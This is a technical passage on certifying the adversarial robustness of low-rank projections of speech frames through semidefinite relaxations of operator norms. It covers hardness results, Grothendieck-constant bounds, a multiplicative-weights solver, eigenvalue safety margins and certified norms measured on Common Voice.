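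The guarantee is tighter for some narrower classes of matrices. In the maximum cut problem, M is the Laplacian of a graph, whose rows sum to zero and whose off-diagonal entries are never positive. Heilman and colleagues recall that for these matrices the true maximum is at least 0.87856 times the relaxation's value, so the relaxation overestimates the norm by at most 6.7%. The matrix for the columns at 120° is half the Laplacian of a triangle, and the relaxation overestimates its norm by 6%, close to that limit. The projections used on speech frames do not in general have this sign pattern, so only the 25% limit applies to them.

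### Why no efficient method does better on every matrix

The hardness of maximum cut leaves open the possibility of a better method. Its threshold of 16/17 applies to the squared norm, so for the norm itself it rules out only methods that always come within about 3%. A stronger theorem rules out any guarantee tighter than 25%. *Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) mentions this theorem in passing, describing the factor 2/π that Nesterov's algorithm achieves for positive semidefinite matrices as sharp unless P = NP.

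*Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) gives an earlier version of the theorem that assumes the Unique Games Conjecture. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) assumes only P ≠ NP. It shows that for any ε > 0, approximating the norm to within a factor better than √(2/π) + ε is NP-hard. The result is stated for the 2→1 norm, which measures inputs in the ℓ2 norm and outputs in the ℓ1 norm. It also holds for the ∞→2 norm, because the 2→1 norm of a matrix equals the ∞→2 norm of its transpose.

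The reduction starts from a labelling puzzle on a graph, in which each node needs a label and each edge allows only certain pairs of labels. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles that can be solved completely from puzzles in which no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges. The reduction gives each node a vector with one entry per label and writes the edge rules as linear equations. A linear map then tests each node's vector a. One suitable test averages |±a_1 ± a_2 ± … ± a_k| over all choices of signs. If a puts all its weight on one label, this average equals the length of a. If a spreads its weight thinly over many labels, the signed sum is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, and the average is only about √(2/π) times the length.

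A solvable puzzle therefore produces a map with norm 1, while a hopeless one produces a map with norm close to √(2/π). An efficient algorithm that always approximated the norm within a better factor than this could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. So unless P = NP, any efficient method that always returns a valid upper bound on the ∞→2 norm must overestimate it by nearly 25% or more for some matrices.

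P ≠ NP is still an assumption, though Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have considered the algebraic problem a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The hardness theorem also applies only to the worst-case matrices. It doesn't rule out a slower or more specialised method that finds a tighter bound for a particular speech projection.

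### Outputs measured in the ℓ1 norm

The proof with the random plane needs M to be positive semidefinite, which AᵀA always is. It stops working when the certificate measures the change in the representation by the sum of absolute entries, the ℓ1 norm. This measure is useful if the next step computes scores as weighted sums: when no weight exceeds c in absolute value, no score can move by more than c times the ℓ1 change. For a cap on every input entry, the worst ℓ1 change is the ∞→1 norm,

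$$\|A\|_{\infty\to1}=\max_{x_j,\,z_i\in\{-1,1\}}\ \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,z_i\,x_j .$$

The attacker chooses the signs x, and the signs z turn each output entry into its absolute value. The relaxation replaces each sign in x and z with a unit vector. The worst-case ratio of the relaxation's value to the true norm, over matrices of all dimensions, is Grothendieck's constant K_G.

Whether a speech certificate needs K_G depends on the form of the representation. For example, a rank-200 projection of frames of 1,200 numbers can output either the projected frame, with all 1,200 entries, or the 200 coefficients within the subspace. In the first case, the matrix is positive semidefinite and the best z equals x, so the ∞→1 norm equals the squared ∞→2 norm, as Awasthi and colleagues note, and the worst ratio is again π/2. In the second, the matrix is 200 × 1,200 and the π/2 argument no longer applies. The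 two outputs have the same ℓ2 norm but different ℓ1 norms. Certifying the ℓ2 change of the coefficients and multiplying by √200 would avoid K_G, but can loosen the bound by a factor of 14.

In an indefinite quadratic form, such as the difference between the energy that a perturbation δ puts into two frequency bands, the same δ appears on both sides of the matrix, and the ratio for the standard relaxation can grow with the logarithm of n. Letting the two copies of δ vary separately also gives a valid bound. This bound is within a factor of K_G of the maximum over separate copies, but that maximum may exceed the true one, for which both copies must be equal.

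| Quantity | Matrices | Worst overestimate by the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| ∞→2 norm | AᵀA is a graph Laplacian | 6.7% |
| ∞→2 norm | any | 25.3% |
| ∞→1 norm | positive semidefinite | 57.1% |
| ∞→1 norm | any | between 77.3% and 78.0% |

The percentages are smaller for the ∞→2 norm partly because the relaxation bounds the square of that norm, and taking the square root reduces a 57% error to 25%. The relaxation bounds the ∞→1 norm directly, so its error isn't reduced in this way.

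### Grothendieck's constant in 2026

For a general matrix A, the later terms of the arcsine series may be negative and cancel part of the first. The French mathematician Jean-Louis Krivine removed them in the 1970s by changing the vectors before cutting them. Let a_i and b_j be the vectors that solve the relaxation. Krivine's method replaces them with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c a_i · b_j), so that the arcsine returns exactly c a_i · b_j. Such vectors exist for c up to log(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. The average product of two signs is then (2c/π) times the original inner product, which gives

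$$K_G\le\frac{\pi}{2\log(1+\sqrt2)}\approx1.7822 .$$

Krivine conjectured that this upper bound was the exact value of K_G. Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor disproved the conjecture in 2011 by mixing a cut along a plane with a cut of another shape, but their proof gave no explicit new bound. Davie in 1984 and Reeds in 1991 independently proved the lower bound K_G ≥ 1.6769. No one explicitly improved either bound until 2026, when the upper bound fell by about 10⁻⁵ and the lower bound rose by 10⁻¹² or less.

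In August 2026, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved

$$1.7135\approx\frac{6\pi}{11}\le K_G\le1.7819 .$$

Saha and colleagues proved a limit on every rounding method of Krivine's type, whereas earlier lower bounds came from a single hard matrix. Naor and Regev had shown that mixtures of such methods come arbitrarily close to K_G, so a limit on all of them is a lower bound on K_G. The companion paper, *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026), describes this as the first lower bound on K_G found without building a hard instance. The team credits the discovery of both bounds to its collaboration with an AI research system that it had designed for long projects.

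Other upper bounds followed within weeks. Peng (2026), in *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck constant*, improved the figure slightly in September. In October, Heilman and colleagues proved

$$1.773\le K_G\le1.7799 .$$

Heilman and colleagues alternate between two tasks. Given a candidate hard instance, they look for sign patterns that do well on it and add them to a pool. They then use a linear program to find the instance that is hardest for the whole pool. They use AI-guided heuristics to search for sign patterns, which is slow and NP-hard in general. Both sides of the search give a value of about 1.779, but they could not certify the instances that gave it. Their theorem uses simpler instances, and even for those, AI tools had to prove thousands of numerical inequalities.

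*Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 17 October 2026) gives a marginally lower upper bound of 1.77987164. A November paper, *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), uses AI to tighten one step of the 2011 proof. Its bound is only 10⁻¹⁷ below Krivine's, and well above the October figures, though the improvement is large for that method.

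For general matrices, Briët and colleagues report a theorem by Raghavendra and Steurer that beating the factor 1/K_G, which lies between 0.561 and 0.565, is as hard as the Unique Games problem, which involves satisfying many constraints at once. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by one of its models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the proof and its consequences for semidefinite relaxations. The hardness threshold therefore now holds assuming only P ≠ NP.

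The new upper bounds on K_G don't change a speech model's certificate, because K_G isn't used to compute it. They only lower the guaranteed limit on how much the relaxation can overestimate an ∞→1 norm, from 78.2% to 78.0%.

### A limit of two decibels

For a single linear map with a cap on every input entry and an ℓ2 output, the certified norm exceeds the true norm by at most a factor of √(π/2), or 1.96 dB. If the certified norm is 20, the true norm is at least 15.96. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the certified norm gives a certified ℓ∞ radius at least 79.8% as large as the exact norm would give.

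This limits how much of the gap between an attack and a certificate can come from the relaxation. Suppose the solver has reached the optimum, and an attack on the linear map, under the same budget and in the same basis, moves the output by one tenth of the certified amount. The relaxation overestimates the true norm by a factor of at most 1.25, so some permitted perturbation moves the output about eight times as far as the attack did. This argument applies only to a single linear map, because relaxations of whole networks have no such constant.

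## Computing the bound at the size of a speech frame

For a speech frame of 1,200 numbers, the relaxation optimises over a symmetric matrix X with 720,600 distinct entries. General-purpose solvers can handle this size, but slowly. Awasthi and colleagues replaced them with a short loop that keeps one weight per input and computes a largest eigenvalue on each pass. In exact arithmetic, every pass yields a valid bound. On a real computer, the bound's validity depends on the eigenvalue routine, so the final certificate needs a separate check.

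### Why interior-point solvers slow down

Commercial SDP solvers mostly use interior-point methods, which keep X strictly inside the feasible set and approach the optimum by Newton steps. Each step requires solving a large system of linear equations. Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025), in *cuHALLaR*, attribute the difficulty of large SDPs to storing, inverting and eigendecomposing large dense matrices. For the maximum cut relaxation, which has the same constraints as the program here, *Regularized Warm-Started Quantum Approximate Optimization and Conditions for Surpassing Classical Solvers* (2026) gives the complexity of one step as order n³. Doubling the frame length therefore multiplies the work per step by eight.

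Newton steps give many correct digits, but this precision adds little to a robustness certificate, because a bound that is 1% too high is still valid and the relaxation itself can overestimate the norm by 25%.

### One weight per input

The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues searches for the weights α_i, summing to n, that make the ellipsoid certificate y_i = λα_i as small as possible. It takes the matrix M, a slack δ between 0 and 1 and a damping factor ρ, and starts with every α_i equal to 1. Each iteration has six steps:

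1. Correct the weights: α̃_i = (1 − δ)α_i + δ. The corrected weights still sum to n, and none is below δ.
2. Form the matrix S with entries M_ij/√(α̃_i α̃_j), and compute its largest eigenvalue λ and a matching unit eigenvector u.
3. Set v_i = √n · u_i/√α̃_i, and include vvᵀ in a running average X of these matrices over all iterations.
4. Stop if no entry of v exceeds 1 + δ in absolute value, or if no diagonal entry of X exceeds 1 + δ.
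5. Otherwise multiply each α_i by exp((δ/ρ)(v_i² − 1)), and rescale the weights so that they sum to n.
6. If nλ is the smallest value so far, store it together with y = λα̃.

The vector v is the best attack within the ellipsoid Σα̃_i v_i² ≤ n and reaches vᵀMv = nλ. Since v only has to satisfy the caps on average, it may break some of them. Step 5 raises the weight of every input with v_i² > 1 and lowers the weight of the others. In the next iteration, the same perturbation of an input with a raised weight uses up more of the limit n.

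The program must store the current bound before it stops at step 4. The listing in the preprint stores the running average of the vectors λα̃ alongside the smallest nλ, although the average generally has a larger sum. The conference version stores λα̃ itself, as above.

### Every iteration gives a valid bound

Let D be the diagonal matrix of corrected weights, so that S = D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2). For any vector z, put w = D^(1/2) z. Then

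$$z^\top Mz = w^\top Sw \;\le\; \lambda\, w^\top w \;=\; \sum_i \lambda\tilde\alpha_i z_i^2 .$$

With y = λα̃, the right side is zᵀdiag(y)z, so diag(y) − M is positive semidefinite and y is feasible for the dual program. The entries of y sum to λΣα̃_i = nλ, so the squared norm is at most nλ, whatever the weights and however early the loop stops. The proof doesn't involve ρ, so the bound holds even if a bad choice of ρ wastes time.

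In the first iteration all weights are 1, so a projection gets only the trivial bound √n, about 34.6 for a speech frame. Any better bound has to come from later iterations.

### Two iterations on diag(1, 3)

For A = diag(1, 3), M is diag(1, 9) and the exact squared norm is 10. Take δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2.

In the first iteration both weights are 1, so S = M, λ = 9 and the bound is 18. The eigenvector is (0, 1), which gives v = (0, 1.414). The attack puts the whole perturbation on the strong input, where v₂² = 2 exceeds the cap. The update multiplies the two weights by e^(−0.5) and e^(0.5), and after rescaling they are 0.538 and 1.462.

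In the second iteration the correction moves the weights to 0.584 and 1.416. The diagonal entries of S are 1/0.584 = 1.71 and 9/1.416 = 6.36, so λ = 6.36 and the bound falls to 12.71, with y = (3.71, 9). Now v₂² = 1.41, a smaller violation than before.

The third and fourth bounds are 11.09 and 10.35. In the fourth iteration the largest entry of v is 1.07, below 1 + δ, so the loop stops. The certified norm is √10.35 ≈ 3.217, which is 1.7% above the true 3.162.

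The damping factor in this example is far smaller than the convergence proof allows. The proof uses ρ = n/δ, which is 20 here, and with that value the second bound would be 17.92 instead of 12.71. But a small ρ can make the bound oscillate. If the loop ignored the stopping rule, the fifth bound would be 10.30, and the weight of the weak input would be so small that v would put everything on that input, with v₁² = 10.3. The next update would multiply the weight by about 105, and the sixth bound would jump to 66. Awasthi and colleagues warn of such oscillations. They only slow the computation, because the stored bound never gets worse.

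### The iteration count

Awasthi and colleagues prove that O(n log n/δ³) iterations bring the algorithm within a factor of about 1 + δ of the relaxation's optimum. The averaged matrix X can be used to check how close the best bound is to that optimum. Its objective value is the average of all the bounds nλ so far, so it is at least as large as the best of them. If no diagonal entry of X exceeds 1 + δ, then X/(1 + δ) is feasible for the primal program, and the optimum is at least the best bound divided by 1 + δ.

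It remains to show that the diagonal entries of X, which are the averages of v_i² over the run, fall to about 1. The weighted average of v_i² is 1 in every iteration, so the total weight hardly changes before rescaling. If v_i² averaged 1 + δ for some input, that input's weight would grow by a factor of about exp(δ²T/ρ) in T iterations. No weight can exceed n, so the average cannot stay that high for much more than ρ log n/δ² iterations.

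This argument requires v_i² to stay below ρ, so that no single update is too large. The correction in step 1 ensures this by keeping every α̃_i ≥ δ. Since Σα̃_i v_i² = n, no v_i² can then exceed n/δ. Without the correction, a weight could shrink towards zero and the matching v_i² could grow without limit. Substituting ρ = n/δ into ρ log n/δ² gives n log n/δ³.

With n = 1,200 and δ = 0.1, this expression is about 8.5 million, before any constant factor. If v_i² never exceeded 10 during a run, ρ = 10 would be enough and the count would drop to about 7,000. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use a smaller ρ in practice, and they also stop when the bound no longer improves noticeably.

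Each iteration takes little computation because an eigenvalue routine only needs to multiply S by vectors. For a projection of rank 200 stored as 200 basis vectors, one product takes about 480,000 multiplications. The best earlier guarantee for this SDP, by Arora, Hazan and Kale, grows faster with n but more slowly as δ shrinks. Without constants and logarithms, the new guarantee is better at n = 1,200 only when δ is above about 0.09.

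### Timings from 2020

Awasthi and colleagues compared their algorithm with the commercial interior-point solver MOSEK on random positive semidefinite matrices. Both ran on one core of a Microsoft Surface computer with a 1.9 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. They averaged the running times over five matrices of each size.

| n | Multiplicative weights | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 s | 8.4 s |
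| 1,000 | 5.6 s | 66.6 s |
| 2,000 | 35.7 s | 621 s |
| 4,500 | 519 s | 5,580 s |

The bounds agreed with MOSEK's optimum to within 0.5%. Interpolating to a frame of 1,200 numbers gives a running time of about nine seconds, compared with two minutes for MOSEK. Either time would be acceptable for a single projection, since one bound serves every recording. The difference matters when searching for a good projection, because the search has to certify many candidates.

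The test matrices may have been easy. Awasthi and colleagues drew all entries of A from the same normal distribution, so no input was systematically stronger than another, and the equal starting weights were probably close to optimal. A projection built to have a small norm may need very unequal weights and more iterations.

On a machine with one GPU, 200 iterations took 105 seconds at n = 5,000 and about 1,800 seconds at n = 20,000. If the inputs are raw audio samples at 16,000 per second, 20,000 of them cover 1.25 seconds of sound. The runs stopped after a fixed number of iterations rather than at a target accuracy, so the times don't show how tight the bounds were.

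### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

The fastest new solvers store X as UUᵀ, where U has n rows and a few columns. This makes X positive semidefinite automatically. With n = 1,200 and 50 columns, U has 60,000 entries, compared with 720,600 for X. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that one such solver, cuLoRADS, solves certain SDPs with n = 170 million within minutes. Aguirre and colleagues' cuHALLaR is 2 to 25 times faster than cuLoRADS on many large instances. It solved one problem with n = 8 million and about 300 million constraints in 142 seconds.

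Those records come from other problems. Aguirre and colleagues tested matrix completion, maximum stable sets and phase retrieval. The maximum cut relaxation is much closer to the speech problem, differing only in M, and the older method still does well on it. In *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026), MOSEK was faster on every instance set than both SDPLR, a low-rank solver, and SCS, which avoids Newton steps. GPUs help mainly with large problems. *GPU-accelerated semidefinite programming for causal games* (2026) describes a GPU version of SCS that was slower than the original on the smallest problems and about six times faster on the largest. The 2020 table is therefore a poor guide to the best solver today for a frame of 1,200 numbers, and a new comparison on speech projections would be easy to run.

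A low-rank solver also needs an extra step to certify a bound. The matrix UUᵀ is a primal solution, so its value is at most the relaxation's optimum and is not an upper bound. cuHALLaR obtains a dual solution by computing a smallest eigenvalue and shifting by that amount. Its certificate therefore depends on an accurate eigenvalue, as does the multiplicative-weights algorithm's.

### An eigenvalue that is slightly too small

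The proof that nλ is a valid bound requires λ to be at least the largest eigenvalue of S. Iterative routines approach that eigenvalue from below. The simplest, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by S and returns wᵀSw for the resulting unit vector w. This value cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, so a routine that stops early underestimates it.

At the fourth iteration on diag(1, 3), the diagonal entries of S are 3.84 and 5.17, and the correct bound is 10.35. Power iteration started from (1, 1) gives 9.01 before the first multiplication and 9.97 after the third. Neither is a valid upper bound, because the true squared norm is 10. The error carries over to the robustness guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate that divides by an underestimated norm gives too large a radius.

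Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that underestimating a norm can lead a certifier to certify inputs that are not robust. They examined published software that certifies image classifiers and found a mistake in how its power iteration rescales vectors. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially the same but made the software compute norms that were far too small. The software then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

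Tobler and colleagues' own certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For the matrix S, this means squaring S repeatedly. After k squarings, the square root of the sum of squared entries is at least the 2ᵏ-th power of λ, so its 2ᵏ-th root is at least λ. For n = 1,200 and ten squarings, the result is at most 0.35% too high. This caution made very little difference on a digit classifier, where their verified program certified 95.74% of test images, against 95.76% for the unverified software. But each squaring is a full matrix multiplication, which is a lot of computation to repeat in every pass of a loop.

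### Checking diag(y) − M with a margin

It is cheaper to let the loop use a fast, slightly wrong eigenvalue and to check only the final y. Benedetto Proença, Carli Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Cuts and Fractional Cut Covers*, do this for the maximum cut relaxation, and their procedure carries over directly:

1. Compute the smallest eigenvalue τ of diag(y) − M with a routine for the full set of eigenvalues.
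2. If τ is negative, apply Tropp's repair with a small margin: add −τ + 10⁻⁸ to every y_i.
3. Compute a Cholesky factorisation, a triangular matrix B with BᵀB = diag(y) − M. If the factorisation fails, reject the certificate.
4. Compute f, the square root of the sum of squared entries of the remainder diag(y) − M − BᵀB.

Since BᵀB is positive semidefinite and the remainder has no eigenvalue below −f, adding f to every y_i makes the certificate feasible. The bound on the squared norm is then Σy_i + nf.

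For the false bound of 9.01, the check gives τ = −1.165, and the shift raises the sum to 11.34. This is valid but looser than the 10.35 from an accurate eigenvalue, so a well-converged routine is still useful. When λ is accurate, the margin adds only about 0.000012 to the squared bound for a speech frame. In the experiments of Benedetto Proença and colleagues, nf was never more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the bound.

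Even this falls short of a formal proof, because the computer also rounds while it computes f. Benedetto Proença and colleagues note that evaluating f² in exact rational arithmetic would fix this, though they did not do so. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) describes another way, computing a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue with controlled rounding. In either case, M has to come from the matrix that the speech model actually applies, with its stored and rounded entries, because a certificate for the ideal projection doesn't strictly cover the rounded one.

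## Certified norms measured on speech frames

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Awasthi and colleagues certified projections they had fitted to recorded speech. The certified ∞→2 norms were between 21.3 and 24.4, whereas a rank-200 projection of 1,200 numbers can have a norm from 14.1 to 34.6. These figures apply when an attack is limited in how much it can change each DCT coefficient. Most attacks on speech recognisers instead limit the change to each waveform sample, and against those the projection's advantage largely disappears.

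### Six samples of Common Voice

The recordings came from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) describes the clips as single-channel MP3 files with 48,000 samples per second. At that rate, a frame of 1,200 samples lasts 25 milliseconds, the same length as a Whisper frame, and neighbouring DCT coefficients are 20 Hz apart, up to 24,000 Hz.

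Awasthi and colleagues ran six trials with 1,000 recordings each. In each trial, they cut the recordings into frames, converted the frames to the DCT basis, fitted a rank-200 projection and certified its norm. The certified norms ranged from 21.285 to 24.439. The projection error, the share of the frames that the projection fails to reproduce, ranged from 4.974% to 5.578%.

In the appendix, the caption of the results table gives about 10,000 frames per trial, but the table itself lists between 421,469 and 480,773. The table's counts are more plausible, because 10,000 frames would be about ten per recording, which covers a quarter of a second and is too short for a sentence. The larger counts amount to 10.5 to 12 seconds per recording if the frames lie end to end, or 4.2 to 4.8 seconds if a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds.

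The squared norms are easier to interpret because they bound energy. If an attacker can change each of a frame's 1,200 coefficients by at most ε, they can add at most 1,200ε² of energy to the frame. The certificates prove that no more than 453ε² to 597ε² can reach the representation, or 38% to 50% of that maximum. A projection that kept only 200 coefficients would let through 200ε², or 17%. A certified ℓ∞ radius is inversely proportional to the norm, so the measured values allow a radius 42% to 63% larger than the trivial norm of 34.6 does.

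The relaxation may explain much of the gap to the lower limit of 14.1, but not all of it. It overestimates a norm by at most a factor of 1.253, so even the best of the six projections has a true norm of about 17 or more, assuming the solver came close to the optimum.

The comparison with 34.6 overstates the improvement for another reason, if the frames kept the corpus's sampling rate. A recogniser that works at 16,000 samples per second receives nothing above 8,000 Hz, which is where the lowest 400 DCT coefficients end. A plain filter that keeps those 400 coefficients and drops the other 800 removes nothing such a recogniser would have used. Its norm is exactly √400 = 20, which is below all six certified values. So a good part of the improvement over 34.6 comes from counting 800 coefficients that many recognisers would never receive.

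The fitted projections must also use some of those high frequencies. If a subspace involves only k coefficients, the dual certificate with y_i = 1 on those coefficients and 0 elsewhere bounds the norm by √k. A subspace with a certified norm of 21.3 therefore involves roughly 450 coefficients or more, and at 48,000 samples per second at least 50 of them lie above 8,000 Hz.

The effect of a 5% projection error on a recogniser's accuracy is unknown. If the figure is a share of energy, as the same group defined it in 2019, the discarded part is only about 13 dB quieter than the speech. By comparison, rank-200 projections of small photographs had kept more than 99% of the signal. An average over energy can also hide losses in quiet sounds. Unless the frames are first scaled to equal loudness, a frame with ten times the amplitude counts a hundred times as much, so the fit favours loud vowels over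 faint consonants. One referee for the conference version by Awasthi and colleagues suspected that information lost in the projection explained why certified accuracy on images fell at small radii.

Awasthi and colleagues ended their speech experiment with the certified norms. They did not train, certify or attack a speech recogniser, and in their conclusion they left audio to future work.

### How sparse components lower the norm

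A three-step procedure produced each projection. Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the 200 directions that together carry the most energy in the frames. Sparse PCA then looks for directions that describe the frames almost as well but each use few DCT coefficients. Finally, the multiplicative-weights algorithm certifies the norm of the subspace that these directions span. A poor result in the first two steps leads to a large norm or a large error but does not make the certificate false.

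A common routine for the middle step, scikit-learn's *SparsePCA*, chooses components to reconstruct the data well while penalising their ℓ1 norm. A larger penalty gives sparser components and usually a worse reconstruction. The penalty is a sensible proxy for the operator norm, because the operator norm of a projection is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in its subspace. But sparse PCA penalises only the 200 individual components, and the attacker can use any combination of them.

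The difference can be large, as Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2019 with a family of examples that translate directly to speech frames. Suppose each of the 200 components consists of six equal DCT coefficients, and no two components share a coefficient. Each component is very sparse, with an ℓ1 norm of √6 ≈ 2.45, but their normalised sum spreads evenly over all 1,200 coefficients in the frame. The projection's norm is 34.6, so the components' sparsity does not reduce it.

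Suppose instead that all 200 components spread evenly over the same 480 coefficients, with different patterns of signs. Each component has an ℓ1 norm of 21.9, nine times as large as before. Every combination of components still uses only those 480 coefficients, so the projection's norm is also 21.9, close to the values measured on speech. The norm therefore depends on how many coefficients the components use together, and a penalty on each component lowers it mainly by dropping coefficients that matter little to any component.

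Speech may have done worse than images because pitch varies between speakers and within a sentence. A voiced sound concentrates its energy at multiples of the speaker's pitch, so a few cosine waves can represent a single frame, but a subspace that has to represent all frames needs many more.

The rank r also matters because it sets the lower limit on the norm, √r. A projection of rank 100 could have a norm as small as 10, but its error would be larger. All the experiments in the paper used rank 200, and one referee asked what happens at other ranks. For speech, a curve of certified norm against projection error would be much more informative than six points at one rank.

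### Robust low-dimensional representations

The three-step procedure is a fast substitute for an optimisation problem that the 2019 paper had posed. Put the training frames in the columns of a matrix A. The problem is to find

$$\min_{\Pi}\ \|A-\Pi A\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{rank}(\Pi)\le r,\quad \|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}\le\kappa ,$$

where Π is an orthogonal projection and ‖·‖_F² is the sum of squared entries. Without the limit κ this is ordinary PCA, which a computer solves quickly. With it, the problem already contains a form of sparse PCA at rank 1, where the constraint says that the chosen unit vector has an ℓ1 norm of at most κ. Awasthi and colleagues proved that solving even this case exactly is hard, assuming the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about separating groups of nodes in graphs.

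They also gave an efficient algorithm with a guarantee for every data set. It replaces Π by any symmetric matrix X whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most r. To control the norm, it looks for numbers d_i that satisfy

$$\mathrm{diag}(d)-X\succeq0,\qquad \sum_i d_i\le\frac{\pi}{2}\kappa^2 .$$

This is the dual certificate from the relaxation of the norm, with X now an unknown. The factor π/2 allows for the relaxation's error, so the search doesn't exclude a projection whose true norm is κ.

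The optimal X usually has some eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1, so it is not a projection. The algorithm keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least γ/(1 + γ), where the user chooses γ > 0. If there are more than r of these, it keeps only the r with the most energy. Raising the kept eigenvalues to 1 increases the bound on the squared norm by a factor of at most 1 + 1/γ.

The proof also requires that discarding the other eigenvectors doesn't increase the norm. Removing a positive semidefinite part from a general matrix can increase its ∞→2 norm, so the proof uses the ∞→1 norm instead. Removing such a part never increases the ∞→1 norm, which for a projection equals the square of the ∞→2 norm.

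If some projection of rank r has norm κ and error E, the algorithm finds one of rank at most r with

$$\|\hat\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}\Bigl(1+\tfrac1\gamma\Bigr)}\;\kappa,\qquad \text{error}\le(2+\gamma)\,E .$$

For a speech frame, these constants are too large to be useful. Suppose a projection with norm 20 and error 5% exists. With γ = 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 15% and a norm of at most 35.4, which is weaker than the limit of 34.6 that holds for every projection of 1,200 numbers. With γ = 4, the norm bound falls to 28.0, but the error may reach 30%. The six fitted projections have lower norms and errors than both sets of bounds. The theorem is valuable because it covers every data set and its constants do not grow with the frame length or the rank.

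The 2019 paper also considers an attacker who tampers with the training data before anyone fits the projection. This is a realistic concern for Common Voice. According to Ardila and colleagues, volunteers submit the clips and up to three others vote on whether each clip matches its text. This check would not catch a faint computed signal. If the attacker can change every entry of every frame by up to δ, the energy added to a frame can reach nδ². Awasthi and colleagues prove that a modified version of their algorithm still finds a good projection for the clean data, with an additional error of order κ²δ² per frame. A small norm therefore limits the damage in training as well as in use. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not provide a numerical error bound for speech.

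### From one frame to a whole recording

A recogniser receives hundreds of frames, and the attacker can change all of them. If the frames do not overlap and the same projection P acts on each, the total squared change in the representation is the sum of the squared changes in the frames. The caps apply to each coefficient separately, so the attacker can choose the worst perturbation for every frame at once. The norms therefore combine by adding squares:

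$$\|\mathrm{diag}(P_1,\dots,P_N)\|_{\infty\to2}^2=\sum_{k=1}^N\|P_k\|_{\infty\to2}^2 .$$

The same rule holds for the certificates. Joining the lists y of all the frames gives one long list whose sum is the total of the frames' sums. This doesn't loosen the bound, because the relaxation of the combined problem splits into one problem per frame.

Awasthi and colleagues used this rule for colour images, with a separate projection for each of the three colour channels. On CIFAR-10 the certified channel norms were 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39. The square root of the sum of their squares is 30.22, the combined value given in the paper. The table lists these figures beside the speech results and extends the speech results to one second of sound, which is 40 frames laid end to end.

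| Input | Numbers | Smallest possible norm | Certified norm | Largest possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speech frame, rank 200 | 1,200 | 14.1 | 21.3 to 24.4 | 34.6 |
| One CIFAR-10 channel, rank 200 | 1,024 | 14.1 | 17.4 to 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Three CIFAR-10 channels, rank 600 | 3,072 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 55.4 |
| Forty speech frames, rank 8,000 | 48,000 | 89.4 | 134.6 to 154.6 | 219.1 |

The certified norm grows with the square root of the number of frames, so the bound for ten seconds is √10 times the bound for one second. The norm of the clean representation grows at the same rate if the loudness stays the same, so the bound on the relative change does not depend on duration. For example, if the cap is 1% of the root-mean-square size of the coefficients, the certificates limit the change in the representation to between 0.61% and 0.71% of the norm of the recording's vector.

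Real recognisers use overlapping frames. With 25-millisecond frames and a new one every 10 milliseconds, there are about 100 frames per second instead of 40, and every sample away from the ends belongs to two or three of them. The DCT coefficients are then redundant. Ricaud and Torrésani (2012), in *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications*, describe such systems by two constants, the lower and upper bounds on the ratio of the coefficients' total energy to the signal's energy. If the frames are unweighted, the constants here are 2 and 3, and the average ratio is 2.5.

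The factor √N still gives a valid bound when frames overlap, as long as each frame stays within its caps, but N is now 2.5 times as large, so the multiplier for one second of speech rises from 6.3 to 10. The clean representation grows in the same proportion, because most of the clean sound also appears in more than one frame.

However, overlap can make the bound loose, because the worst perturbation for one frame may conflict with the worst perturbation for the next. For example, suppose four samples a, b, c, d, each at most 1 in absolute value, form two frames, (a, b, c) and (b, c, d), and the projection keeps only the direction (1, 1, −1)/√3. The first frame's output is largest when b and c have opposite signs, and the second's when they have the same sign. The largest total squared output is therefore 10/3, but adding the squares of the two frames' separate maximum norms gives 6. The resulting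 bound on the norm is 2.45, while the true maximum is 1.83.

One could recover the difference by certifying the map from the waveform to all the projected frames as a single matrix. For ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second, that matrix has 160,000 columns. The largest run that Awasthi and colleagues timed had 20,000 and took about half an hour on a GPU. Certifying a few neighbouring frames together and adding the squares of the groups' certified norms would be a compromise that needs less computation.

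### Caps on waveform samples instead of DCT coefficients

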